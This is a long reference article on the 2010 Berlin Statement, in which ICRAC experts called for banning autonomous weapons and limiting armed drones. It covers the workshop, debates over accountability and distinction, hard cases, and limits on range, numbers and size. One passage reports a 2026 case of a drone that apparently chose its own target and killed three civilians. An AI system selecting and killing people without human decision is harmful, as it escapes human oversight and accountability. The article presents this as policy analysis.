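# The 2010 Berlin Statement on robot arms control

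## How the statement was written and who signed it

The Berlin Statement calls for international limits on armed robots. It came out of an expert workshop held in Berlin in September 2010 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of experts that is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A majority of the participants endorsed the statement, and 21 of them signed it. It asks states to ban autonomous robot weapons, new kinds of robotic nuclear weapons and robotic weapons in space. For remotely controlled armed vehicles, which the news then called "drones", it asks for limits on range, payload and endurance, on how many a state may field, and on how small they may be.

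### Armed robots and arms control in 2010

The statement covers tele-operated and autonomous weapons. A tele-operated weapon has no one on board, and a person fires it by remote control. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

In 2010 armed forces regularly used tele-operated weapons, while autonomous weapons existed mostly as plans and prototypes. The physicist Jürgen Altmann told a London audience that May that the United States dominated the field with its Predator and Reaper aircraft (British Pugwash, *Armed robots and military nanotechnology*, 2010). British crews also flew Reapers, releasing missiles and bombs against Taliban targets in Afghanistan from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, about 8,000 miles from the front (Bowcott, *Robot warfare*, The Guardian, 2010). Carlyle (2010), in *Challenging robot warfare*, reported that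 British drones had fired at least 97 missiles in Afghanistan since June 2008, and estimated that 13 drone strikes in North Waziristan, Pakistan, had killed at least 60 people in the first half of September 2010. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) noted that the CIA ran much of the drone campaign and that experts disagreed about whether international law allowed it. The British defence ministry replied to critics that its Reaper crews followed the same rules of engagement as pilots in the cockpit.

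The two kinds of weapon were already harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 law review article by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, cites the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which can search for, track and fire at a target by itself. Gibson's *Humans versus robots* reports a different worry from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of ICRAC, who spoke to Gibson during the week of the workshop. He expected that outsiders would soon be unable to tell whether a person was controlling a machine's weapons. His examples included Taranis, a British experimental aircraft, and the SGR-A1 sentry robots that South Korea had deployed.

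Arms control means agreed limits among states on having, building or using weapons, usually with checks on compliance. International humanitarian law mainly governs how armed forces fight, especially their duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm to them. Marchant and colleagues describe how arms-control treaties vary a good deal in what they forbid. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use such weapons. A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia only capped the number of deployed nuclear warheads, and the protocol on blinding lasers forbids use and trade but not development. ICRAC's founders had in mind preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before a new kind of weapon has spread.

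### The founding of ICRAC

Four academics set up ICRAC at a two-day meeting in Sheffield in September 2009, with one of them taking part electronically. They were Sharkey, Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund, Robert Sparrow of Monash University in Melbourne, and Peter Asaro of the New School in New York. Fleming (2009), in *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*, described them in New Scientist as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) later wrote in *Armed military robots* that the four had read each other's papers and found they shared a concern. All the US forces had included plans for autonomous weapons in their roadmaps since the early 2000s, and governments had not begun to discuss the consequences with one another.

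Altmann was the one with a background in arms control. He had worked on the physics of disarmament for 25 years and had already recommended limits on very small military robots, as he recounted in an interview, Altmann (2010), in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*. That probably explains why the group's founding text is a list of subjects for a treaty and has rather little to say about ethics. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for an urgent international discussion of an arms control regime and proposed five things for that discussion to consider:

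- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, with the reason that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
- limits on the range and weapons of systems with a "man in the loop", and on deploying them in postures that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
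- a ban on developing, deploying and using robot space weapons.

The press took notice, but when asked about government responses, Altmann reported "not many up to now". Military organisers invited the founders to speak at conferences, but most researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had not yet taken up the subject. The founders' next step was the Berlin workshop, where they wanted to develop the five points into concrete proposals. They hoped that some state would then take the initiative.

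### The workshop and the vote

The workshop, "Arms Control for Robots – Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems", ran from 20 to 22 September 2010. The German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British grant-maker, paid for it. The German foundation's project page, *Arms Control for Robots* (Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, 2010), describes the organisers' plan. They expected to establish the facts and trends in the arming of uninhabited vehicles, better understand their implications for peace and the law of war, and recommend preventive limits and ways to verify them. They also wanted to work out how to get such rules adopted.

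The organisers planned to invite as speakers most of the scholars who had written on the ethics, law or security effects of unmanned vehicles, along with some people from military research and planning. They also planned to invite the Red Cross, some politicians or their staff, and a few representatives of non-governmental organisations. Bowcott, writing four days before the meeting, also mentioned peace activists, human rights lawyers and opponents of the arms trade. The meeting was not limited to people who already agreed with the organisers, so a unanimous text was never very likely.

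Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland presented the first draft. Gubrud (2012) later recalled in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that he had argued that the rule "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the "kernel" of a convention, and that ICRAC's wider aims would fit naturally around it. The participants then worked on the text together. A majority voted in favour of it, and 21 people signed.

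In a note to the published version, ICRAC acknowledged that not everyone endorsed the statement. Participants disagreed about details of the wording and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy. Some could neither vote nor sign because of the institutions they worked for. The note doesn't include a vote count, so the size of the majority is unknown. The 21 signatures aren't a reliable guide to it, since a person could vote for the text but choose not to sign.

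Ten of the signatories worked in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. Sixteen gave a university as their affiliation. The other five were a journalist, an independent consultant, and three researchers, one each at Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, PRIF and a small security think tank in Berlin. All four founders of ICRAC signed, as did Gubrud. None of the 21 gave a government department, the Red Cross or a human rights organisation as an affiliation.

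The signatories were a narrower group than the one the organisers had announced. On 17 September, Wallach and Allen (2010) posted a list of 18 expected participants on their blog, *Moral Machines*. Eight of them signed: Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale; Colin Allen, of Indiana University; Altmann; Asaro; Sharkey; Sparrow; Lambèr Royakkers; and Niklas Schörnig. The ten who did not sign include Uta Zapf, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament; Götz Neuneck, a physicist at a peace research institute in Hamburg; Dennis Gormley, a specialist in missile proliferation; and Joanne Mariner, a human rights lawyer.

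The evidence doesn't support treating those ten names as a list of dissenters. Some may have cancelled, left early, or been among those whose employers ruled out signing. There is a little more evidence only about Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had argued that autonomous weapons might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A post of 26 September on Wallach and Allen's blog mentions conversations with him in Berlin the week before, so he was at least in the city. His name is not among the signatures, and given his published views, disagreement is the most likely reason, though no source confirms it.

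The best date for the vote is 22 September 2010, the last day of the workshop. Marchant and colleagues, with Arkin among the co-authors, gave the statement that date when they cited a copy from an older ICRAC web address. ICRAC's website dates the participants' endorsement to October 2010, but the vote cannot have been that late. A blog post of 25 September, Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), already contained the five central beliefs in the same words as the version on ICRAC's site and linked to the full statement. October may be when ICRAC finished collecting signatures, since in the founders' account the signing came after the vote, but this is a guess.

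### What the text contains

In the statement's preamble, the signatories call for an international discussion of the dangers of armed robots. The dangers they list are a faster pace of war, damage to existing arms control, worse asymmetric warfare and less stable relations between states. For autonomous systems, they add indiscriminate or disproportionate force and confusion over who is responsible for war crimes.

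The statement then lists five beliefs. The signatories hold that the long-term risks of these weapons outweigh any short-term benefits. They also hold that machines must not decide on the use of force, and that at least one person must always be personally accountable for it. They believe that the increasing pace of war makes it harder for people to decide responsibly, and that one-sided robotic warfare leads to forms of fighting that make the robot owners' own citizens less safe. Finally, they hold that sending an uncrewed vehicle gives a state no legal right to violate another's sovereignty.

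The signatories then call for a treaty regime with three prohibitions (autonomous robot weapons, nuclear arms on new kinds of robotic systems, and robotic space weapons) and four restrictions. Three of the restrictions limit tele-operated vehicles' range and payload, their endurance, and the number each state fields. The fourth applies to armed uninhabited systems below a minimum size, but the text gives no figure for that size.

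A long footnote to the second belief specifies which decisions must stay with people: killing, injuring or incapacitating a person, starting a fight between military units, and starting a war. It leaves exact definitions to negotiators and allows for exceptions, such as where automation has long been customary or protects human life from an immediate threat. It also rejects in advance the argument that robots will need to decide for themselves to survive and win against other robots.

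The Berlin Statement is firmer than the 2009 mission statement, in which the founders proposed only that a discussion "should consider" a ban. Gubrud stressed that the new wording was "We believe", and that the signatories were declaring a new principle without claiming to derive it from existing law. The principle also expanded from decisions to kill people to any use of force, including force that only injures and combat between military units. The demand that a person be accountable and the limits on numbers, endurance and size are also new.

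In two places, though, the signatories asked for less than the mission statement had. The mission statement proposed banning nuclear weapons on all unmanned systems, while the Berlin Statement mentions only new kinds of these systems, which would leave existing nuclear missiles alone. The Berlin Statement also drops the proposed restrictions on deployments that threaten other states.

### First reactions in the press

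Bowcott's article in the Guardian announced the meeting on 16 September, and the Taipei Times (2010) reprinted most of it on the day the workshop opened. Most of the article is about drones and the civilians they killed, but Sharkey told Bowcott that his biggest concern for the future was autonomous systems that choose their own targets.

The British technology site The Register ridiculed the meeting in a report of 4 October headlined *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots*. Much of the article consists of jokes about the founders' other research interests. It makes one serious point, that crewed bombers might replace the drones and kill more people, and cites Dresden as a reminder of what human decisions had led to. It also quotes Sharkey's press release at length. Sharkey admitted in the release that the participants had not reached a consensus on all of the issues, but reported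 agreement that states should act to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots. The quoted summary of the approved text includes restrictions on Predators and Reapers for targeted killings in countries not at war, although the statement itself names no aircraft and does not mention targeted killing.

The New York Times reported on the meeting on 27 November, in a passage that ICRAC posted under the heading *New York Times: War Machines* (2010). The newspaper dated the meeting to October, a month too late. It also attributed the call for limits to a group that included human rights advocates and government officials. People from both groups were on the guest list, but none of the 21 signatories signed in either capacity.

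## The rule that machines must not decide to use force

The Berlin Statement's ban on autonomous weapons is based on the second of its five beliefs. In the text on ICRAC's website, the signatories call it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in conflict or war. They also require a person to be legally accountable for each such decision and its foreseeable consequences.

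The verbs "control", "determine" and "decide" cover different cases. A machine that selects a target and then waits for a person to confirm the attack has not decided to use force, though it may well have determined the outcome. A missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person controls the force in some sense. The signatories did not say which of these cases they meant to forbid, and their footnote only partly clarifies this.

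### What the footnote covers

Killing a person is the most obvious of the four decisions that the footnote reserves for people. The signatories added force that injures or incapacitates, which extended the rule to robots with weapons that aren't meant to kill. Such robots already existed. Marchant and colleagues describe MAARS, an American ground robot that could carry a machine gun or grenade launcher as well as various non-lethal weapons.

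The list also includes starting combat between military units. If two uncrewed aircraft opened fire on each other over a disputed border, this would break the rule even if nobody was hurt, because the clash might start a war by accident. The last item is starting a war, a decision that governments take themselves.

The list leaves out some uses of force. For example, a machine that picks out and destroys an empty radar station during a battle neither targets a person nor starts the combat. The signatories probably meant to forbid this too, since they wrote that the decisions "include" these four and their main sentence covers force in general. But a state could still cite the list to argue that the rule covers only these four decisions.

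Negotiators may also make exceptions for automation that protects human life from an immediate threat and for automation that "has long been customary". The moral case for the first exception is clear. Custom doesn't provide a similar case for the second, since anti-personnel mines were customary for decades before most states banned them. The second exception looks like a practical concession, because no navy was going to scrap the automatic guns that protect its ships.

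The Berlin Statement also rejects military necessity as a reason for letting robots decide to use force. Combined with the exception for protecting life, this oddly means that a crewed ship may carry an automatic gun against incoming missiles, but an uncrewed ship may not carry the same gun to protect itself unless negotiators decide that custom covers it.

The statement does not define "autonomous". Altmann defined the term for armed uninhabited vehicles in 2013. He used the usual test, whether the machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision, and added that a general authorisation doesn't count as such a decision. A commander who orders a machine to attack whatever enemy tanks it finds in a valley has given only a general authorisation, so the machine is still autonomous under this definition. Arkin uses nearly the same definition in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight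 of the Non-combatant*. He broadly agrees with ICRAC's founders on what these weapons are but disagrees with them about what to do with them.

### Who answers for the killing

Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, published the main argument behind the demand for accountability three years before the workshop. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would require too many resources. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when a machine does it.

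His first premise is that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. To kill people without that is to treat them like vermin, he writes, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers the candidates:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers about the system's limits, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control.
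- The commanding officer answers for a shell that lands off target, having accepted that risk by firing. A machine that really chooses its own targets is different, and the more it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- The machine itself can't take the blame, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer. Asaro had a similar doubt, which Marchant and colleagues report: deterrence and rehabilitation don't seem to apply to robots.

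Since no one is left to blame, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't control them but who are too immature to be blamed.

Most critics hold the commander responsible. Arkin argues that robots have no moral agency, so they raise the same question of responsibility as other weapons, and a human must always be responsible. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that robots would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Marchant and colleagues suggest that civilian programmers might also be liable, for example if they failed to write code that recognises a white flag.

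Sparrow had anticipated the reply about commanders. An officer can always be held legally responsible, but he thinks this would sometimes mean punishing the officer for something they couldn't control. His objection depends on whether someone who knowingly sends out an unpredictable machine has accepted responsibility for whatever it does. They probably have if the machine compares shapes with a stored list, and Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons. His argument is much stronger against machines that reason about their orders, but those were hypothetical.

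The Berlin wording also leaves part of this problem unsolved, because it makes a person accountable only for "foreseeable" consequences and so doesn't cover choices that nobody could have foreseen. The accountability rule therefore needs to be paired with the ban on machines deciding to use force.

### Telling civilians from fighters

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and Sharkey objected that no computer system could do this at close quarters. In an article for Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British organisation, he warned against giving decisions about human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid".

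Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, explains why it is so hard for a machine to judge whether an attack is lawful. The machine has to tell a person with a rifle from a person with a folded umbrella, from many angles and in all kinds of light. It also has to understand what it sees, because in some countries men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and old tanks may stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. Even an enemy soldier is not a lawful target while trying to surrender, or if the attack would kill too many civilians for the military advantage it brings. Weighing that advantage requires knowing what other ways there are to destroy the target and whether the chance will come again.

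Arkin answers that soldiers often do badly at this too. Marchant and colleagues, including Arkin, repeat six reasons from his 2009 book for expecting robots to do better one day. Robots don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are unsure. They feel no fear or anger. They may have better sensors than people, and they can combine information from more sources in less time. They could also avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, robots that worked alongside soldiers could report war crimes.

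Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software module that would apply the rules of engagement to decisions about attacks (Dabringer 2010, *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*). His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation, and he was modest about the results so far. He thought robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers in narrow kinds of situation, "but not soon and not easily", and that there might then be a moral duty to use them. He therefore called a ban premature, though he supported a moratorium.

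Several of Arkin's reasons support using machines without letting them decide to shoot. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger from the people below and can also hold fire. As Asaro has argued, a program that recognised civilians better than soldiers do could advise a soldier without being able to shoot. A lack of emotion is not clearly an advantage either. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, argues that these weapons dehumanise both the targets and the people who use them, and that supporters of "more humane" machines rely on an idealised picture.

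Sparrow also questions Arkin's standard of comparison, under which a weapon is acceptable if it leads to fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers cause. Someone who thinks that attackers owe something to each person they attack need not accept that standard. Sparrow expects the use of autonomous weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, to remain unethical for the foreseeable future. But he concedes that in narrowly restricted settings, the machines' limitations don't rule out every use.

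The argument from inability supports a ban only as long as machines are bad at the task. The signatories wanted a rule that would still apply as machines improved, so they needed a reason why a person should decide even if a machine would do it better. Sparrow argues that killing by robot is disrespectful because it fails to acknowledge the enemy's humanity. He admits that the strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the commander's tool, the disrespect depends on convention, much as a gesture is an insult only where people take it as one. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises critics not to rely on human dignity alone, since other weapons violate it too.

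A convention is a weaker foundation than the word "unacceptable" suggests, but it suits what the signatories were doing. If enough states declared that being killed on a machine's decision is degrading, the declaration would help make it degrading.

### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

Philosophers still disagree about the rule, but armies already use AI in weapons. Kakissis (2026) reported in October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Some of the automation helps weapons cope with jamming. AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course, according to *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

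Other reports describe machines that do more. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, published an article by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026) headlined, in rough translation, "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". It quotes someone amazed that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away when the user may not see it at all.

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes the most serious case. Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and could still read its object-recognition code. Euromaidan Press, which published the report, classed the attack as a strike on civilians. The code is good evidence that the drone could recognise kinds of object by itself, but weaker evidence that no person confirmed the target. The investigators also belong to one side of the war.

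Sharkey's line about stupid machines is dated, because a computer that fits inside a drone can now find things to attack. But finding targets is much easier than the task he said machines would fail. Recognising a van doesn't reveal who is inside it, and none of these reports offers evidence that a drone can recognise a surrender or weigh the danger to civilians. The argument that machines can't make such judgments still holds for attacks on people in towns and villages, where it was always strongest, but it is now much weaker for attacks on tanks or warships far from any civilians. AI is improving so quickly that it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on what machines still can't do.

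### A handicap for every army

The signatories admitted that their principle might make armed robots less effective, particularly against each other, and wrote that this was "to be welcomed". They also called the principle "equitable". They seem to have reasoned that an army wants robots that decide for themselves largely because its opponents may get them, so if no army has them, none falls behind and people keep control of the fighting.

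Sparrow had described the alternative to this rule in 2007. Weapons that wait for a person to decide will tend to lose to weapons that don't, so once one country has autonomous weapons, all the others have a powerful incentive to get them. This explains why the signatories were so firm about military necessity. Each army's need is real, but other armies create it, and a treaty that everyone obeyed could remove it. It is unclear whether inspectors could verify that everyone obeyed.

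The rule could apply equally to every country and still restrict some more than others. A robot that may attack only with a person's approval needs a working link to that person, unless the person has approved the target in advance. As Sparrow noted in 2016, few countries can launch the communication satellites that long-range drones depend on, and an enemy would probably attack those satellites early in a major war. Submarines in combat have to stay silent to avoid detection, which makes a link hard to maintain. The rule would least restrict countries with plenty of satellites and good protection against jamming, and an army whose drones keep losing their signal would have reason to doubt that it was equitable.

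### Hard cases

The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships fits both of the footnote's exceptions, since it is long established and protects the crew from immediate threats. To stop such exceptions from spreading, Altmann proposed limiting them to weapons that existed by 2000, have targets that are simple to recognise, and are used where a person could not react in time. Sparrow instead excludes Phalanx by definition, calling it "automatic" and reserving "autonomous" for systems complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why.

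Aegis, the fire-control system on many of the same navy's ships, is harder to classify because it can comply with the Berlin principle on one setting and need an exception on another. Marchant and colleagues list four settings, ranging from one in which people keep the firing decision to a "casualty" setting in which the system does what it calculates is necessary to save the ship.

CAPTOR is an American sea mine that holds a torpedo and can launch it at a submarine without a human decision. Submarines have crews, so this is lethal force against people, and a mine that lies in wait isn't usually protecting anyone from an immediate threat. Only custom could excuse it. But custom would also have excused anti-personnel mines, which Sparrow objects to partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. It's hard to accept both his argument and the exception for custom.

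Altmann's definition covers vehicles, so it leaves out South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, which is fixed in place, but the Berlin principle applies to any machine. The gun complies with the principle if a guard approves every shot. If it fires by itself, South Korea would have to argue that it protects soldiers from immediate threats. Marchant and colleagues retell a scenario that suggests why negotiators should be wary of that argument. A bartender points his fingers like a gun at a customer to scare away his hiccups, and a robot sentry mistakes the gesture for a threat and shoots the bartender.

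A drone that steers itself for the last stretch after a person has picked the target is easier to accept, because the person made the decision to kill. Sparrow thought that such "fire and forget" weapons raised no new ethical questions. The drone breaks the Berlin principle only if the verb "control" is read so strictly that many guided missiles would be outlawed too. It becomes harder to accept if it loses its target and attacks a similar one nearby, because then nobody chose what it hit. The principle does not apply to self-steering that has no role in firing. For example, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian ground robot that used AI to navigate on a combat mission.

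Software that proposes targets for a person to approve is probably the hardest case for this rule. Gubrud (2015), who had drafted the statement, later asked whether "selection" might consist of a system reporting some targets and getting a "Go" from a human. Sparrow had raised the same problem with fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear that the pilot is to blame. The signatories required a human decision and an accountable person, but they set no minimum for the time or information that person must have. An officer who approved a target every few seconds would comply with the rule as written. Later proposals for "meaningful human control" try to address this problem.

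### Signatories who doubted a ban

Wallach and Allen signed the statement and would have preferred that autonomous systems never decide to start using lethal force. By 2013, however, they doubted that a blanket ban was the right way to achieve this. According to Altmann and colleagues, Wallach and Allen thought that negotiators would struggle to define autonomy and that inspectors would struggle to verify what a robotic system could do. They also feared that some states would accept the risk of unethical attacks for a military advantage.

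They proposed starting with an order from the US president limiting when American autonomous weapons could initiate lethal action, and offered several versions of the wording. If other countries followed, the principle might become part of international humanitarian law without a long treaty negotiation. They conceded that the plan centred on the United States and might not stop the weapons by itself.

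The idea had come to Wallach while he was changing planes in Washington, within sight of the Capitol, according to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014). In *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), he read the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as an attempt to calm the public and block restrictions. He was still promoting a presidential order three years later, when The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (2016) set out his proposal. The order would declare that lethal autonomous weapons violate existing humanitarian law. Relying on existing law differs from Gubrud's view of the Berlin Statement as a new principle, and it would spare governments from having to agree on a new one.

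Armin Krishnan, a political scientist who also signed, had been sceptical of a ban in a 2009 book. According to Altmann, Krishnan thought that states were unlikely to accept one and that verifying it would require too much access to a robot's software and memory. He preferred to confine autonomous weapons to areas containing only military targets, limit their range and firepower, fit them with a safety switch and forbid self-learning software. Altmann replied that someone would have to keep watching the area for civilians, which would remove much of the military benefit, and that a ban on learning software would be even harder to verify than a ban on autonomous attack.

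## The case for limiting remotely controlled weapons too

A person fires a Predator drone's missiles, so a rule against machines deciding to use force would not cover the drone. The signatories still wanted limits on remotely controlled weapons, because they thought armed robots endanger peace even under human control.

A year before the workshop, Sparrow (2009) argued for limiting remotely controlled weapons in *Predators or Plowshares?*. He accepted that uncrewed weapons keep soldiers out of danger and that live video can help them attack more selectively. But he worried that if every country pursues these advantages without restraint, all of them may end up worse off than if none had started. The same reasoning supports the signatories' belief that the long-term risks outweigh the short-term benefits.

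Sparrow also rejected the popular argument that killing at a distance is enough by itself to justify arms control. Predator crews could serve a whole combat tour in Iraq without leaving Nevada and kill people they had only seen as pixels, which might make killing easier. But sailors who shell a coast from miles offshore and B-52 crews who bomb an area have hardly any contact with their victims either, and people tolerate those forms of war. The Berlin Statement's argument is about what governments and their opponents will do, and it doesn't mention the operators' psychology.

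### How remote control could make war more likely

Sparrow expected governments to go to war more readily if they could fight mainly with machines. He had the United States in mind, where politicians believed the public would not tolerate many casualties. The American drone campaign fits his prediction. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Can the use of unmanned systems be regulated?*, George W. Bush ordered fewer than 50 drone strikes as president, while Barack Obama oversaw more than 400 in four years. This doesn't prove that drones caused the increase, since Obama also had more of them and might otherwise have sent bombers or commandos. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) cites war games as further evidence that leaders take risks with uncrewed aircraft that they would avoid with crewed ones.

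The belief about sovereignty addresses the same temptation. It adds little to the law, because the United Nations Charter already forbids force against another state's territory and has no exception for uncrewed aircraft. The American government justified its strikes in Pakistan and Yemen as part of a war on terrorism, so the signatories were answering an argument it wasn't really making. They had a better practical point, which was that a government that risks no pilot may treat crossing a border as a minor matter even if the country on the other side disagrees.

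The signatories also believed that one-sided robotic warfare makes the robot owners' own citizens less safe. An enemy who can't reach a drone crew in Nevada has a reason to attack people who are easier to reach. Neither Sparrow's article nor the statement develops this argument, and the evidence for it is thin. The Heinrich Böll Foundation reports that in 2011 and 2012 police in the United States and Germany arrested people accused of planning to crash drones full of explosives into buildings. Altmann and Sauer note that Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State have all used armed drones. Steve Wright, one of the signatories, was therefore right when he called it naive to think that only governments would have these weapons, in a Guardian remark reposted by ICRAC (2010). But armed groups attacked civilians long before anyone used drones against them, and it is hard to show that drone strikes increased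 those attacks.

The claim about speed is more convincing for governments than for drone crews. In the passage that ICRAC posted, the New York Times illustrated the claim with a gun that shoots without a human, which is an autonomous weapon. Remote control slows a crew down, because the signal can take up to a few seconds, and a Reaper crew may watch a target for hours before firing. A government facing such aircraft has less time to react. Sparrow pointed out that long-endurance drones could give a country a permanent armed presence just outside its rival's airspace or coastal waters. The rival would have very little warning of an attack, so it would be under pressure to mobilise early and might do so by mistake.

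### How two fleets could start a war by accident

Altmann's main example of this danger, from 2013, is a crisis in which two fleets of armed drones meet at close range. It might develop as follows, even with a person controlling every weapon:

1. Each side keeps its drones near the other's to watch them. Both know that a coordinated first attack could destroy much of the opposing fleet, so the side that waits may lose.
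2. An operator sees a flash on the screen. It is sunlight glinting off a wing, but it looks like a rocket motor.
3. Suppose the fleets are 10 km apart and a missile travels 1 km per second. It would arrive in ten seconds. If the signal delay uses up two of them, the operator has eight seconds to decide.
4. The operator can't check the flash in that time and fires to save the fleet.
5. The other side sees a real launch and fires back. Each government now hears that its forces are under attack, and one of them orders strikes on the other's airfields.

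Altmann and Sauer, who give the sun glint example, compare this situation with the Cold War. American and Soviet warning systems also produced false alarms, including one from sunlight reflected off clouds. But a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave people time to discover the mistake.

Altmann and Sauer were writing about autonomous swarms, whose software would have to react in a fraction of a second. As a harmless example of how two programs can drive each other to extremes, they describe two Amazon booksellers whose pricing software raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in 2011 before one of the sellers stepped in. Stock exchanges have an authority that can suspend trading when this happens, but hostile armies have no shared authority that could halt their weapons.

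With people in control, the fourth step isn't inevitable. The operators are in no danger, and a government that loses only machines has less reason to retaliate than one that loses pilots. In this respect drones are safer than crewed aircraft in the same standoff, and neither Altmann nor Sparrow gives this much weight. Their better argument is that remote control may not last, because commanders who expect to lose a fleet during those eight seconds will want software that fires for them.

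### What each limit would prevent

Limits on range and payload make a surprise attack deep inside another country harder. Limits on endurance stop armed drones from waiting near a border for days. Sparrow had suggested that if states refused both kinds of limit, they could instead forbid armed drones within a certain distance of other countries in peacetime. This rule dealt with the border problem more directly than the limits the signatories chose, and would have let armies keep the range and endurance that made them want drones.

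The limit on numbers addresses attacks that overwhelm a defence with more aircraft than it can shoot down. Altmann and Sauer feared that swarms might attack the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. Even if such an attack were unlikely to work, the possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

Very small drones could help assassins and terrorists, and inspectors would struggle to find them. Altmann proposed banning all uninhabited vehicles below a minimum size, which he put between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. He included civilian and unarmed vehicles because someone could arm them without any visible change. He allowed a few exceptions, such as robots that search collapsed buildings. Today this ban would outlaw many hobby camera drones.

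The ban on new robotic nuclear weapons was meant to protect existing treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Altmann worried that a country could build a nuclear drone with the same range and argue that it wasn't a missile. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed new types as long as each side showed them to the other, so it would not have stopped the uncrewed nuclear bomber that some Americans were discussing.

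In space, the danger is an attack on the satellites that warn of nuclear missiles. A robotic satellite that can dock with another to repair it could also be used to disable one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits weapons of mass destruction on satellites but not other weapons. Since almost any weapon in space would be uncrewed, a ban on robotic space weapons would ban nearly all space weapons.

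### Altmann's model and two test cases

The signatories gave no figures for their four restrictions, but Altmann later suggested some. He would have preferred to ban all armed uninhabited vehicles and had accepted the Berlin limits as a compromise. His model for the figures was the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact capped their tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The negotiators wrote the definitions so that a vehicle counts with or without a crew. The treaty defines a battle tank, for example, as a tracked, armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 mm.

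The definition of a combat aircraft has no minimum size. Read literally, it would make a country give up a fighter jet for every tiny armed drone. Altmann doubted that anyone would accept this, so he proposed extra classes for light aircraft, with empty-weight boundaries of 100 and 1,000 kg for aeroplanes and 50 and 500 kg for helicopters. A country could have at most a few times as many aircraft in a light class as in the full-sized one. He relied mainly on weight because inspectors can weigh a drone, while range, payload and endurance are harder to define and check.

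The Berlin limits affect the Reaper differently from the small attack drones now common in Ukraine. Small drones vary a lot, but slides by Altmann (2013) list an early example, the American Switchblade. It could fly 10 km and stay up for 10 minutes, and it weighed 2.5 kg including its launcher and bag.

| Berlin limit | Reaper in 2010 | Small attack drone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range and payload | Restricted: it carries missiles and bombs over long distances | Hardly affected: it carries a small charge over a short distance |
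| Endurance | Restricted: it can patrol for many hours | Not affected: it flies for minutes |
| Number | Probably within a ceiling: the US Air Force had 54 in 2012 | Far above any ceiling that Altmann considered |
| Minimum size | Not affected | Some models banned, depending on where negotiators set the limit |

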